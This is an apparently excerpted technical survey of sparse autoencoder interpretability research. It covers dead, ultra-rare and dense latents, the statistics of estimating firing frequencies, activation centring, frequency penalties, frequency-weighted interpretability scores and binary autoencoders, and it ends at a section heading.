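Latents with the same encoder direction measure the same quantity and differ only in the cutoff at which they fire. If one fires when that quantity exceeds 3 and another when it exceeds 3.5, the second can fire only on tokens where the first does. Their frequencies are two points on the tail of a single distribution, so counting them as two rare features would be a mistake. The histogram doesn't show this because it counts each latent separately. Anyone counting rare features should also compare encoder directions and check which latents fire together.

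The rare latents contributed little to reconstruction. Nanda measured how much of the MLP layer's contribution to the model's predictions was preserved when the autoencoder's output replaced the layer's activations. This share was 92% with the rare latents and 91% without them. Forcing the encoder to avoid the direction these latents shared led to a new rare group around a different direction.

A reader of Nanda's post suggested that these latents were still dying. A latent's weights change only when it fires, so going from firing very rarely to never firing could take an extremely long time. Latents under pressure to stop firing might also converge on whichever direction keeps them inactive on nearly all the data. However, the rare latents became more frequent late in Nanda's training run, which counts against this explanation.

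Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) identified the shared direction. The rare latents put almost all their encoder weight on a few neurons that were weakly active across the whole dataset. The autoencoder subtracts its decoder bias from the input before encoding, which left each of these neurons with a steady nonzero value. If that value is 0.2 and the encoder weight is −5, the neuron lowers the latent's pre-activation by 1 on every token, just as a lower bias would. Frequent latents had similar weights on these neurons, but also had large weights on others.

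Anthropic proposed that the L1 penalty had suppressed the rare latents before their decoder directions became useful, and that every time one fired, training pushed it to fire less, until only the weights that acted as a negative bias remained. This would also explain why different starting points gave the same direction, since the weakly active neurons belong to the language model, not the autoencoder.

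### How precisely a sample measures a rare frequency

Even for a single latent, the left end of the histogram is imprecise. Over N independent tokens, the number of firings has mean Np and standard deviation √(Np(1 − p)). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative error of the estimated frequency, which for small p is about

1/√(Np)

Precision therefore depends on the number of firings, however many tokens it took to collect them. For a sample of 10 million tokens:

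| True frequency | Expected firings | Relative error | Chance of no firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 | 3% | practically zero |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 10% | practically zero |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 32% | 0.005% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 58% | 5% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 100% | 37% |

Ten firings are consistent with any true frequency from about 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence. Reducing the error to 10% at a frequency of 10⁻⁶ would take 100 million tokens. (Tokens from the same document are not independent, so real errors are larger.)

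A latent's mean firing strength can be much easier to estimate than its firing frequency. If σ/μ is 0.2, ten firings are enough to estimate the mean strength to within about 6%. Nearly all the error in the latent's overall mean activation then comes from the frequency estimate, which is another reason to report frequency and strength separately.

When a latent does not fire at all, the sample gives only an upper limit on its frequency. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this limit for small drug trials in which no patient has a given side effect. The probability of seeing no events in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to α and solving for p gives the upper limit at confidence 1 − α:

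p_max = 1 − α^(1/N)

An event that never occurs in a sample may still have a nonzero rate. If none of seven patients loses hearing, for example, the true rate of hearing loss could still be as high as 28% at 90% confidence. If a latent never fires in N tokens, the upper limit on its firing rate at 95% confidence is about 3/N, or 3 × 10⁻⁷ for 10 million tokens. A latent with that rate would fire about 2,400 times over the 8 billion tokens on which Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoder.

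"Dead" therefore means little without the size of the sample. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, counted a latent as dead if it did not fire on 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues adopted the same rule. Others used larger or much smaller samples:

| Work | Sample without a firing | Upper limit on p (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | 100 million tokens | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
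| Templeton and colleagues; Gao and colleagues | 10 million tokens | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 1 million simulated vectors | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Simon and colleagues | 100,000 held-out examples | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |

A latent with a frequency of 10⁻⁵ would have a 37% chance of counting as dead in the smallest of these samples and almost no chance in the others. However, Simon and colleagues found that the share of dead latents in their own autoencoders stopped falling at around 100,000 examples, so few of those latents can have had frequencies just below what a sample of that size would reliably detect.

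The sample size matters more as autoencoders grow. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and found that 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents were dead. L0 was below 300 in all three. In a 10-million-token sample, each live latent would therefore fire on average at most about 2,900 times in the smallest autoencoder and 260 times in the largest, so more of the largest autoencoder's rare but working latents would be expected to fire less than once per sample.

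This is unlikely to explain most of the 65%. Using the same definition, Gao and colleagues found that only 7% of the latents were dead in an autoencoder with 16 million. They initialized each latent's encoder vector in the same direction as its decoder vector and added an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. Without such measures, up to 90% of latents died in their tests.

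Whether a latent counts as dead also depends on the kind of data in the sample. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, defines a latent as dead if it fires on none of the training documents or queries. In one autoencoder with 9,216 latents, 64 of them active at a time, 29% were dead. An auxiliary loss reduced this to 0.4%. Some latents that never fired on this medical text might still fire on text about other subjects.

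Simulated data can show whether a latent that almost never fires represents a rare feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw more dead latents at an L0 of 15, especially in Matryoshka autoencoders, and found that these latents still fired, but extremely rarely. The rarest true feature in SynthSAEBench fires about 500 times in a million samples, so a latent that fires less than once in a million cannot be tracking any of the true features correctly. They concluded that training had converged to a poor solution. Language models have no known minimum feature frequency, so this argument cannot be applied to them.

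### Latents that are dead before training starts

A larger sample can help distinguish dead latents from ones that rarely fire, but it doesn't show why latents die. Simon and colleagues trained autoencoders with identical settings on models of language, images, proteins and DNA. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Within ESM3, a protein model, the share of dead latents ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

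They traced the difference to the model's activations. Let M be the vector of average activations, with one entry per dimension, and S the vector of standard deviations. Their measure is the ratio of the lengths of the two vectors:

γ = ‖M‖/‖S‖

A high γ means that some dimensions have a large value that hardly changes from one input to the next. Before training, the biases are zero and each latent has a random encoder vector w, so its pre-activation on an input x is

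w · x = w · M + w · (x − M)

The first term is a constant shift, and the second varies with the input. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent with a weight of +0.01 on that dimension gets a constant shift of about +10 and fires on every input, while a latent with a weight of −0.01 gets a shift of about −10 and never fires.

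For random encoder vectors, both terms are approximately normal, and the standard deviation of the shifts across latents is γ times that of the second term across inputs. Each latent is then the Gaussian ReLU unit described earlier, with a random mean. At γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, only about 16% of latents would have a positive pre-activation on 0.1% to 99.9% of inputs.

A latent can be dead at this stage in two ways. It is dead by ReLU if its pre-activation is never above zero. Among N inputs, the largest upward fluctuation is typically about C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) standard deviations, or 4.26 for 100,000 inputs, so a latent whose shift is further below zero than that stays silent. The expected share is

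P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

A latent is dead by TopK if its pre-activation is sometimes positive but never among the k largest. When γ is high, nearly the same k latents win on every input, namely those with the largest shifts. With n latents, the share that never win is approximately

P(never in the top k) ≈ Φ(t − C/γ), where t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

This second share includes the latents that are dead by ReLU. For n = 8,192 and k = 64, t is 2.42 and the formulas give:

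| γ | Never above zero | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| very large | 50% | 99.2% |

Sample size has little effect on the predicted share of latents dead by ReLU. At γ = 5, going from 10,000 inputs to a million lowers it only from 23% to 17%.

Simon and colleagues tested the formulas on 454 combinations of model and layer. The rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents before training was 0.89 for death by TopK and 0.82 for death by ReLU. This strongly supports the formulas, because they have no parameters fitted to the data. The result depends on rescaling every input to the same length before computing γ. Without rescaling, the correlation within one image model, DINOv3-7B, was −0.61.

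The formula for ReLU overestimated how many latents died in some layers because their activations had heavier tails than a Gaussian. In one layer of ESM3, the largest fluctuation was typically 8 standard deviations, rather than the 4.3 expected for a Gaussian, which was enough to activate some latents that the formula counts as dead.

### How dead latents revive

A dead latent gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so its encoder weights do not change. It can start firing again only if something else in the autoencoder changes. Simon and colleagues studied this process in simulated data, where they could set γ directly.

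Latents that were dead because they never entered the top k revived fairly quickly. The latents that fire on every input first learn to reproduce the average activation, and then their activations shrink, so other latents need a smaller activation to enter the top k. At γ = 20, most of this revival happened within about 200,000 training steps.

Latents that were dead by ReLU could revive only if the bias learned the average activation and cancelled the shift. When Simon and colleagues froze the bias, these latents never revived. The bias learns slowly because changes to it, unlike changes to the encoder weights, are not multiplied by the large input. At γ = 20, the bias had moved about 90% of the way to the average activation after 2 million steps. At γ of 30 or more, it had moved only 50–70% of the way, and 75–90% of latents were still dead.

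AuxK applies a ReLU before using the dead latents, so those with negative pre-activations get no gradient from it either. It helped mainly by keeping the pre-activations of other latents from falling below zero while activations were shrinking, but it no longer prevented this at γ = 30.

Centring the activations from the start, by subtracting their average, avoids the problem because every shift is then zero. Before training, 83% of latents on ESM3 were dead without centring and almost none were dead with it. On AlphaFold3, the share fell from 98% to less than 5%. The extra live latents were also useful. On ESM3, a centred autoencoder with 2,048 latents captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an uncentred one four times as large. Centring changed little on GPT-2, which has a low γ.

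In four of 19 models, a few extreme tokens distorted the mean, making it a poor choice for centring. In a layer of the language model ModernBERT, subtracting the mean raised the initial share of dead latents from 55% to 89%. Subtracting the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the tokens, reduced the share to zero.

Centring does not prevent all dead latents. In Evo1, a DNA model, 73% of latents were dead before training even after centring, because four of 4,096 directions held 99% of the variance and only latents aligned with them could reach the top k. Rescaling all directions to equal variance prevented these deaths. A strong L1 penalty can also kill latents during training, as it did to about 80% of them on one layer of an image generator, even with centring. Latents killed this way most closely match Anthropic's account of the ultra-rare cluster.

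## Latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens

Dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of tokens, lie at the opposite end of the frequency histogram from dead ones. They are few but produce many of the firings. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied autoencoders for the small language model Gemma 2 2B. By their figures, an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on the final layer had about 105 dense ones, which make up 0.6% of its latents but add at least 10 to L0.

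The texts that activate a dense latent often seem to have nothing in common, so researchers have disagreed over whether dense latents are training errors or real signals that the model carries on much of its input.

### Training again without the dense directions

Sun and colleagues tested whether the training procedure creates dense latents regardless of its input. They trained a TopK autoencoder on the final layer and found the subspace spanned by its dense latents, which is the set of all linear combinations of their directions. They then set the part of each activation vector inside that subspace to zero and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. If the training procedure were responsible, the new autoencoder should have had about as many dense latents as the first. As a control, they trained a third autoencoder after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents.

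Almost no dense latents formed when the dense subspace was removed, but they formed as usual when the control subspace was removed instead. The result was the same for autoencoders with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents levelled off within about 100,000 training steps, so longer training did not remove them.

This is good evidence that dense latents depend on something in the activations, but the control could have been stricter. It matched the number of directions removed, not the amount of variance. A latent's contribution to the reconstruction has a mean square of p(μ² + σ²), so at equal strengths a latent that fires on 30% of tokens contributes 300 times as much as one that fires on 0.1%. The experiment also cannot distinguish one dense feature from many sparse features that share a direction, because removing the direction would eliminate both. Sun and colleagues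 suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of this kind.

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop version, reports that autoencoders with different random starting points learned the same dense subspace but different dense latents within it. The subspace is therefore more likely to be a property of the language model than any single dense latent is.

The workshop version also found that dense latents were unusually similar to the autoencoder's bias vector. Some of them may help represent the average activation, which the bias could do alone. Simon and colleagues saw constantly active latents learn the average early in training because the bias learns slowly, so the latents that resemble the bias could still be partly a training artefact.

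### Two latents for one signed quantity

Most dense latents come in antipodal pairs, two latents with nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measured this with an antipodality score. For latent i, it is the highest value over all other latents j of

sim(encoder i, encoder j) × sim(decoder i, decoder j)

where sim is cosine similarity. If two latents have an encoder similarity of −0.95 and a decoder similarity of −0.97, their product is 0.92. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues checked for this and found that scores near 1 came only from opposite pairs. Most latents with a firing frequency above 0.3 scored over 0.9. The same trend appeared in GPT-2, in another layer of Gemma, and in both JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders.

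Opposing pairs of latents arise because activations cannot be negative. *AbsTopK* (2025) gives the example of an axis that runs from negative to positive sentiment. One signed number could represent a text's position on this axis, but an ordinary autoencoder needs one latent for each end. *AbsTopK* proposes keeping the activations with the largest magnitudes, whatever their sign.

Suppose a quantity x follows a standard normal distribution, and two ReLU latents encode its positive and negative parts. Each fires on half of all tokens, with a mean strength of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60 when it fires. These figures don't show that the latents are related, but the two latents never fire together. Two independent latents with the same frequency would both fire on a quarter of tokens.

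Their variances do not add up to the variance of x either. Write Y₊ and Y₋ for the activations of the two latents, so that x = Y₊ − Y₋. The product Y₊Y₋ is always zero, so the covariance is −p₊μ₊p₋μ₋, and

Var(x) = Var(Y₊) + Var(Y₋) + 2p₊μ₊p₋μ₋

In the example, each latent has a variance of 0.34, so the two variances add up to 0.68. The remaining 0.32 comes from the covariance, which separate descriptions of the latents omit.

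A latent's zeros are also ambiguous. When Y₊ is zero, x may be close to zero or strongly negative, and only the other latent's value distinguishes the two cases.

How often these latents fire depends on where the autoencoder places zero. Suppose a direction encodes a token's position in texts of 1,024 tokens, and the autoencoder uses one latent for positions after the zero point and another for positions before it. If the zero point is position 512, each latent fires on 50% of tokens, with a mean strength of 256 positions when it fires. If the zero point is position 256, the first latent fires on 75% of tokens with a mean of 384, and the second on 25% with a mean of 128. The model's representation is the same in both cases, but anyone comparing single latents would report a large change in both frequency and strength.

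*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives that, with a weak sparsity penalty, a variable should get one latent if it is active less than half the time and a pair of opposite latents if it is active more often. Simulations confirmed the threshold.

An L1 penalty gives the same threshold. If the penalty is too weak to distort the reconstruction, the autoencoder can represent x by its deviation from any constant b. The average penalty is then proportional to the mean of |x − b|, which is smallest when b is the median. A non-negative variable that is zero more than half the time has a median of zero, so it never falls below the median and one latent is enough. Otherwise the median is above zero, and values below it need a second latent.

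That second latent can be very misleading. For example, suppose a feature is present on 80% of tokens, with a mean strength of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. Its median over all tokens is about 4.7. The first latent fires when the feature is stronger than this, and the second fires when it is weaker. The second fires most strongly, at 4.7, on the 20% of tokens where the feature is absent, so its top examples would have only the feature's absence in common. Using the pair lowers the average penalised strength from 4.0 to 1.6.

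A histogram of activations projected onto the shared direction would help show whether two latents with opposite directions encode one signed quantity or two sparse features. A single hump that runs through zero suggests one signed quantity, while a spike at zero with a small separate hump on each side suggests two sparse features. Opposite directions alone do not prove that there is one quantity, since two separate sparse features could also point in opposite directions, and different statistics on the two sides do not prove that there are two features. Wieciech and colleagues set out to test whether one signed latent can represent an axis whose sides differ in scale as well as frequency. If there is a single quantity, the projection's mean, spread and shape describe it better than two sets of p, μ and σ.

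### What dense latents track

Sun and colleagues found six kinds of dense latent and used an automated test for each:

| Kind | What it tracks | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in magnitude |
| Context-binding | Which of two ideas in the current text is active | Over 75% of changes under steering go the right way |
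| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next-token prediction | Over 20% of encoder weight in the ten weakest output directions |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share a letter |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word class predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 |
| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

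(AUC measures how well a classifier separates two groups, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.)

For position latents, Sun and colleagues correlated distance with the projection onto the latent's direction rather than its activation, because they thought the direction encoded position even when the latent was below its threshold. Position is a plausible dense feature because it is relevant to nearly every prediction. Latents that track sentences and paragraphs were most common before layer 10, and meaningful-word latents were also mainly in early layers.

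Alphabet latents were dense only in the final layer, where 21 of them made up a fifth of all dense latents. Those for single letters such as R and M fired on 11–16% of tokens, while one for words starting with "br" fired on 0.6%. The 10% cutoff therefore counts some latents as dense and excludes others with a similar function.

#### The entropy test

Nullspace latents are harder to explain from text. A language model's unembedding matrix turns the final vector into a score for every next token. Some directions barely affect these scores, even though activations can be large along them. Only 0.4% of the final layer's latents met the nullspace test, but three quarters of these were dense, and those dense ones made up 40% of all dense latents.

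Such a direction can still affect predictions through RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its overall size before the unembedding. Suppose the part of the vector that directly affects the scores has length 3 and the ignored part has length 4, so the whole vector has length 5. Removing the ignored part would reduce the length to 3 and make every score 5/3 times as large. A gap of 3 between two tokens' scores would grow to 5, raising the odds between them from about 20 to 1 to about 148 to 1. A large value in the ignored direction therefore makes the model's predictions more spread out, or higher in entropy.

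Sun and colleagues removed the information along individual nullspace directions and measured the change in entropy on 10,000 tokens. Some directions had a much larger effect than those of 50 randomly chosen latents. Removing one pair's direction lowered entropy, as in the example. The effect shrank substantially when they kept the RMSNorm scaling fixed, which is strong evidence that it works through the scaling. The two latents' combined activation also correlated strongly with entropy. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, and their role remains unclear.

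#### The steering test

Some dense latents in the middle layers fire on long stretches of text whose subject varies from one text to the next. A pair in layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one article, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair acts as a register for whichever idea is currently active.

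To test this, Sun and colleagues had Gemma continue texts of at least 400 tokens without steering, then with steering towards each latent in a pair. Steering replaced the activation along the pair's direction with twice the strength the chosen latent had earlier in the text. A second language model judged whether each continuation was closer to the passages where one latent had fired or to those where the other had. They then counted how many changes of verdict went in the intended direction, which would be about half if steering had no directional effect. For two pairs they describe in detail, the shares were 76.5% and 81.5%.

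For the pairs that scored highest, the judge rated 2–5% of cases unclear when it compared continuations with passages from the same text, but 53–80% when the passages came from other texts. This fits the register hypothesis, but a continuation of an article about a casino will resemble that article more than unrelated ones whatever the latents represent. The steering's success is better evidence that these directions affect content. Sun and colleagues still could not rule out a single abstract meaning that nobody has identified.

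If the register hypothesis is correct, the firing frequency of such a latent over a large collection of texts is not very informative, because firing means something different in each text. Written explanations have the same problem. A language model explained one of these latents as mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet when given examples from a single text, but produced explanations such as "references to an action or event" when given examples from several.

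All six kinds together cover less than half of the dense latents. The evidence that dense latents reflect the model's activations is therefore much stronger than the evidence that most of them are interpretable.

### Why an L0 penalty allows dense latents

A few months earlier, in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had tried to remove dense latents. They began with the reason a JumpReLU autoencoder, which trains with an L0 penalty, produces them at all. With M latents and firing frequencies pᵢ, the average penalty per token is

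λ Σ pᵢ = λ M p̄

where p̄ is the mean firing frequency. The penalty depends on the mean of the frequency histogram but not on its spread. A dense latent costs nothing extra if other latents fire less often to compensate, so training will keep it if it lowers the reconstruction error. The same applies to TopK, which fixes L0 directly.

For example, 1,000 latents have an L0 of 10 if each fires on 1% of tokens. They also have an L0 of 10 if ten of them fire on half of all tokens and the other 990 each fire on about 0.5%.

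Smith and colleagues replaced the L0 penalty with a quadratic-frequency penalty:

λ Σ pᵢ(1 + pᵢ/p₀)

The constant p₀ sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. For a latent far below p₀, the penalty is almost the same as before. A latent at exactly p₀ costs twice as much, and well above p₀ the cost grows with the square of the frequency. Training estimates each pᵢ from the current batch of tokens. With λ = 1, the two cases compare as follows:

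| Penalty | 1,000 latents at 0.01 | 10 latents at 0.5, 990 at 0.00505 |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 10 | 10 |
| Quadratic-frequency, p₀ = 0.1 | 11 | 35.3 |
| Quadratic-frequency, p₀ = 0.01 | 20 | 262.5 |

At p₀ = 0.1, the ten dense latents account for 30 of the 35.3.

The penalty affects a single latent through its slope, λ(1 + 2p/p₀), which is the added penalty per extra firing. With λ = 1 and p₀ = 0.1, the slope is 1.1 for a latent that fires on 0.5% of tokens and 11 for one that fires on 50%. In the earlier one-feature example, the JumpReLU threshold settled at the square root of the added penalty per firing, which was 1 under an L0 penalty with λ = 1. Under the new penalty, the threshold for a latent that still fired on half of all tokens would be √11, or about 3.3, so the latent would lose its weaker firings.

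Penalising only the squared frequencies would be simpler, but it would eliminate very rare latents along with dense ones. Σ pᵢ² equals M times the sum of the squared mean and the variance of the frequencies, so minimising it at a fixed mean pulls all latents towards the same frequency. Smith and colleagues kept the linear term to avoid this.

### Results, and scores weighted by frequency

Smith and colleagues trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with p₀ set to 0.1 or 0.01. At the same L0, the new penalty gave slightly worse reconstruction than the standard JumpReLU penalty, but reconstruction still compared well with that of TopK and Gated autoencoders. The new penalty suppressed dense latents and left the rest of the histogram almost unchanged, especially at p₀ = 0.1.

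A language model wrote an explanation of each latent from sample texts, then used it to estimate how strongly the latent would fire on other texts. The auto-interpretability score is the rank correlation between these estimates and the actual strengths.

The usual summary is the average of these scores over latents, which gives a dense latent no more weight than one that fires once in a million tokens. Smith and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical autoencoder that has M latents and an N-dimensional input. N of the latents reconstruct the input completely but are uninterpretable. Each of the other M − N fires on one specific two-word sequence. If M is much larger than N, the average score is excellent, even though the interpretable latents contribute nothing to the reconstruction.

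They therefore weighted each latent's score sᵢ by its firing frequency:

Σ pᵢsᵢ / Σ pᵢ

The weighted average is the expected score of a firing picked at random, and its denominator is L0. Suppose M is 131,000 and N is 3,500, the two-word latents score 0.9, and the others score 0.1 and fire on every token. The plain average is 0.88. The weighted average is only 0.10, because at most one two-word latent fires on each token, while all 3,500 of the others do.

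An L0 of about 3,500 would make the problem obvious in that autoencoder, but the problem also arises at ordinary values. Suppose the L0 is 100, and 100 dense latents that each fire on half of all tokens score 0.1, while the rest of the 131,000 latents score 0.8. The plain average is still 0.80, but the average weighted by firing frequency is 0.45 because half of all firings come from the dense latents.

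In the experiment, unweighted average scores showed no clear pattern across designs. Weighted averages tended to be higher with the quadratic-frequency penalty than with the standard JumpReLU penalty, although Gated autoencoders scored best at low L0. For most designs, the weighted average fell as L0 rose. With the quadratic-frequency penalty, the average rose again beyond a certain L0, and Smith and colleagues could not explain why.

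### Whether the penalty only splits dense latents

Smith and colleagues were unsure whether the penalty was an improvement, partly because it might simply divide a dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. Such a split can lower the penalty without changing L0 or the reconstruction. Suppose a latent for late positions fires on half of all tokens, and five latents replace it, each for late positions in one kind of text, with a frequency of 0.1. With λ = 1 and p₀ = 0.1, the penalty falls from 0.5 × (1 + 5) = 3 to 5 × 0.1 × (1 + 1) = 1.

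The higher weighted scores in the experiment suggest that the original latent did not just split into five equally uninterpretable ones. Such a split would leave the weighted average unchanged, because the five latents have the same combined frequency as the original. But the five could still be easier to explain while being further from how the model works. For example, "late in a news article" may score better than "late in the text" even if the model represents position the same way in every kind of text.

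In a comment on the post *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a reader argued that dense latents might be directions in a subspace that really is dense, and that breaking them up could raise interpretability scores while moving the autoencoder away from the model's features. The reader also asked why the spread of frequencies should matter, when the standard penalty at least relates to the description length of the activations.

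In reply, the team conceded that something pathological of this kind was "pretty plausible" and presented the penalty as a proof of concept. But they defended ad hoc training methods, which they said have often worked well in machine learning when the evaluation measures what researchers care about. The reader accepted that principle but doubted that auto-interpretability scores meet the condition. Sun and colleagues later published results that strengthen the objection, since position and entropy are dense signals that an autoencoder ought to represent. They name this penalty as one of the efforts their findings challenge.

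Google DeepMind later used a version of the penalty in a large public release of autoencoders for the Gemma 3 models, described in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). The autoencoders combine two penalties. The main one squares the gap between each token's number of active latents and a target. The other penalises each latent for firing frequently across tokens. These correspond to population and lifetime sparseness respectively, so controlling one does not control the other. With an aggressive setting of the frequency penalty, no latents fired on more than 10% of tokens. Among the remaining latents, more frequent ones were still slightly less interpretable.

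According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every model in the release had a frequency penalty that prevented dense latents from forming, so their absence is not evidence that Gemma 3 lacks dense features. A researcher could look for a dense feature, such as token position, by fitting a direction to Gemma 3's activations and examining the projection onto it. The researcher could then check which latents share that direction and how often at least one of them fires.

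## Binary autoencoders: what is lost when strength is removed

Many latents have a clear meaning when they fire strongly and no obvious one when they fire weakly. If firing strength were just noise, an autoencoder could discard it and record only whether each latent is on or off. Researchers have built binary autoencoders that do this, and comparing them with ordinary ones helps show what strength contributes.

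### Strong and weak firings of the same latent

Researchers warned against judging a unit by its strongest examples before sparse autoencoders were applied to language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT. One neuron seemed to represent song titles in one collection of texts and dated historical events in another. They attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and partly to the texts, since common collections cover only narrow slices of possible English sentences. They compared collections, not strong and weak activations, but the strongest examples are also a narrow slice of what activates a unit.

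A 2023 Anthropic study of a one-layer model measured the effect of activation strength using a latent for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. Arabic's share of those tokens rose from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% when its activation was above 5.

Even the weakest firings raised the chance that a token was Arabic from 0.13% to 25%, or nearly 200-fold. An on-off version of the latent would give the same 81% chance for every firing, so it could not distinguish weak evidence of Arabic from near certainty.

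Templeton and colleagues ran a similar test on more abstract latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, using Claude 3 Opus to rate how well each latent's label fitted about 1,000 of its firings. The strongest firings of a "Golden Gate Bridge" latent were almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Strength might represent the model's confidence, or how central an example is to the concept. But weak firings could also come from interference between overlapping directions, or from a label that is slightly wrong.

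Templeton and colleagues did not expect very weak firings to mean much. They had found that rounding them to zero could make latents more specific without adding much reconstruction error. The small increase in error is plausible if strengths are roughly exponentially distributed, because the weaker half of the firings then supplies only 15% of a latent's total activation and 3% of its total squared activation.

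Weak firings matter more when firings are counted. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, notes that the median firing of the "Golden Gate Bridge" latent was irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own ratings. Reading Anthropic's graph by eye suggests that the label fitted fewer than 10% of firings. The post gives the example of shutting down an AI system when a "code error" latent fires too much. Weak firings would cause many false alarms, and a higher threshold would miss some real errors.

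### Sampling across the range of strength

An explanation that has to cover all of a latent's firings needs examples from its whole range of activation strengths. There are two common ways to divide that range. The Anthropic team cut it, from zero to the maximum, into 11 intervals of equal width. Deciles instead split the firings, ranked by strength, into ten groups with the same number of firings in each.

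Sampling from equal intervals of strength and sampling from deciles can give very different examples. Suppose a latent fires 10,000 times with exponentially distributed strengths and a mean of 1. Its strongest firing will be about 9.8. If an analyst divides the range into ten equal intervals, the lowest contains about 62% of the firings and the top five together contain less than 1%. Drawing equally from each interval would therefore take half the examples from less than 1% of the firings. Equal intervals are useful for checking whether a latent's meaning changes with strength, while deciles give a better idea of a typical firing.

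*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of choosing the examples a language model uses to explain a latent. Using only the strongest examples often gave concise explanations that did not fit its weaker firings. Sampling from every decile of activation strength sometimes gave explanations too broad to be useful. If a latent's weak and strong firings have different causes, better sampling will reveal the problem but cannot produce a short explanation that covers both.

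### How much an on-off description can keep

Paulo and colleagues argue that an explanation should mainly predict whether a latent fires. They reason that because latents are so sparse, a binary predictor could capture most of the variance by predicting the mean strength when the latent is active and zero otherwise.

The variance formula for the two-part model shows when this is true. A perfect predictor of this kind leaves only the variation in strength among active tokens, pσ², so the share of variance it captures is

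(1 − p)μ² / [(1 − p)μ² + σ²]

For a rare latent, this share is close to 1/(1 + σ²/μ²), which is 96% when σ/μ is 0.2, 80% when it is 0.5 and 50% when it is 1. An on-off description therefore works well for a latent that always fires at a similar strength, but poorly for one with exponentially distributed strengths, however rarely it fires.

### Forcing activations to 0 or 1

Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) wanted to remove the weak firings that make latents hard to interpret. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, they describe an ordinary latent whose firings in the top seven deciles of strength occur inside Python docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write within their code. In the lower deciles, it fires in many contexts unrelated to code.

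Their binary autoencoder adds one step to a TopK autoencoder:

x̂ = W_dec Binarise[TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)] + b_dec

After TopK has kept the k largest pre-activations, Binarise replaces each positive one with 1 and everything else with 0. The decoder then adds each latent's vector at full length or not at all, so the firing frequency p fully describes a latent's activation distribution.

Binarising can help with the unwanted firings only if the constraint leads training to produce different latents. If the docstring latent kept firing on the same tokens, about 30% of its firings would still be unrelated to docstrings, and they would look the same as the others. Raising its threshold to the 30th percentile instead would remove them and keep the strength of the rest.

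Quirke and colleagues trained with a straight-through estimator, as in JumpReLU, and used the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, as the substitute slope. A temperature of 2 made training more stable. If the temperature divides the pre-activation, as is usual, the substitute slope is 0.125 at zero, about 0.05 at 4 and 0.003 at 10. A latent far above zero therefore gets little signal through the estimator about whether it should have fired.

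A variant called GroupMax divides the latents into k equal groups and keeps only the largest in each. It improved reconstruction and made it possible to use Gumbel-Softmax, a method that makes a random choice among options differentiable. But two latents in the same group can never fire together, even if the features they represent often occur together.

Most of the experiments used transcoders, which have the same structure as autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. These also had a skip connection, a separate linear map from input to output. Quirke and colleagues trained them on two small language models, SmolLM2-135M and SmolLM2-1.7B, generally for 10 billion tokens, although the main comparison of loss used 20 billion. They did three training runs per setting on the smaller model. Binary autoencoders needed a different optimiser from most of the others because nearly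 all their latents fell out of use under Adam, the standard choice.

### What the binary versions gained and lost

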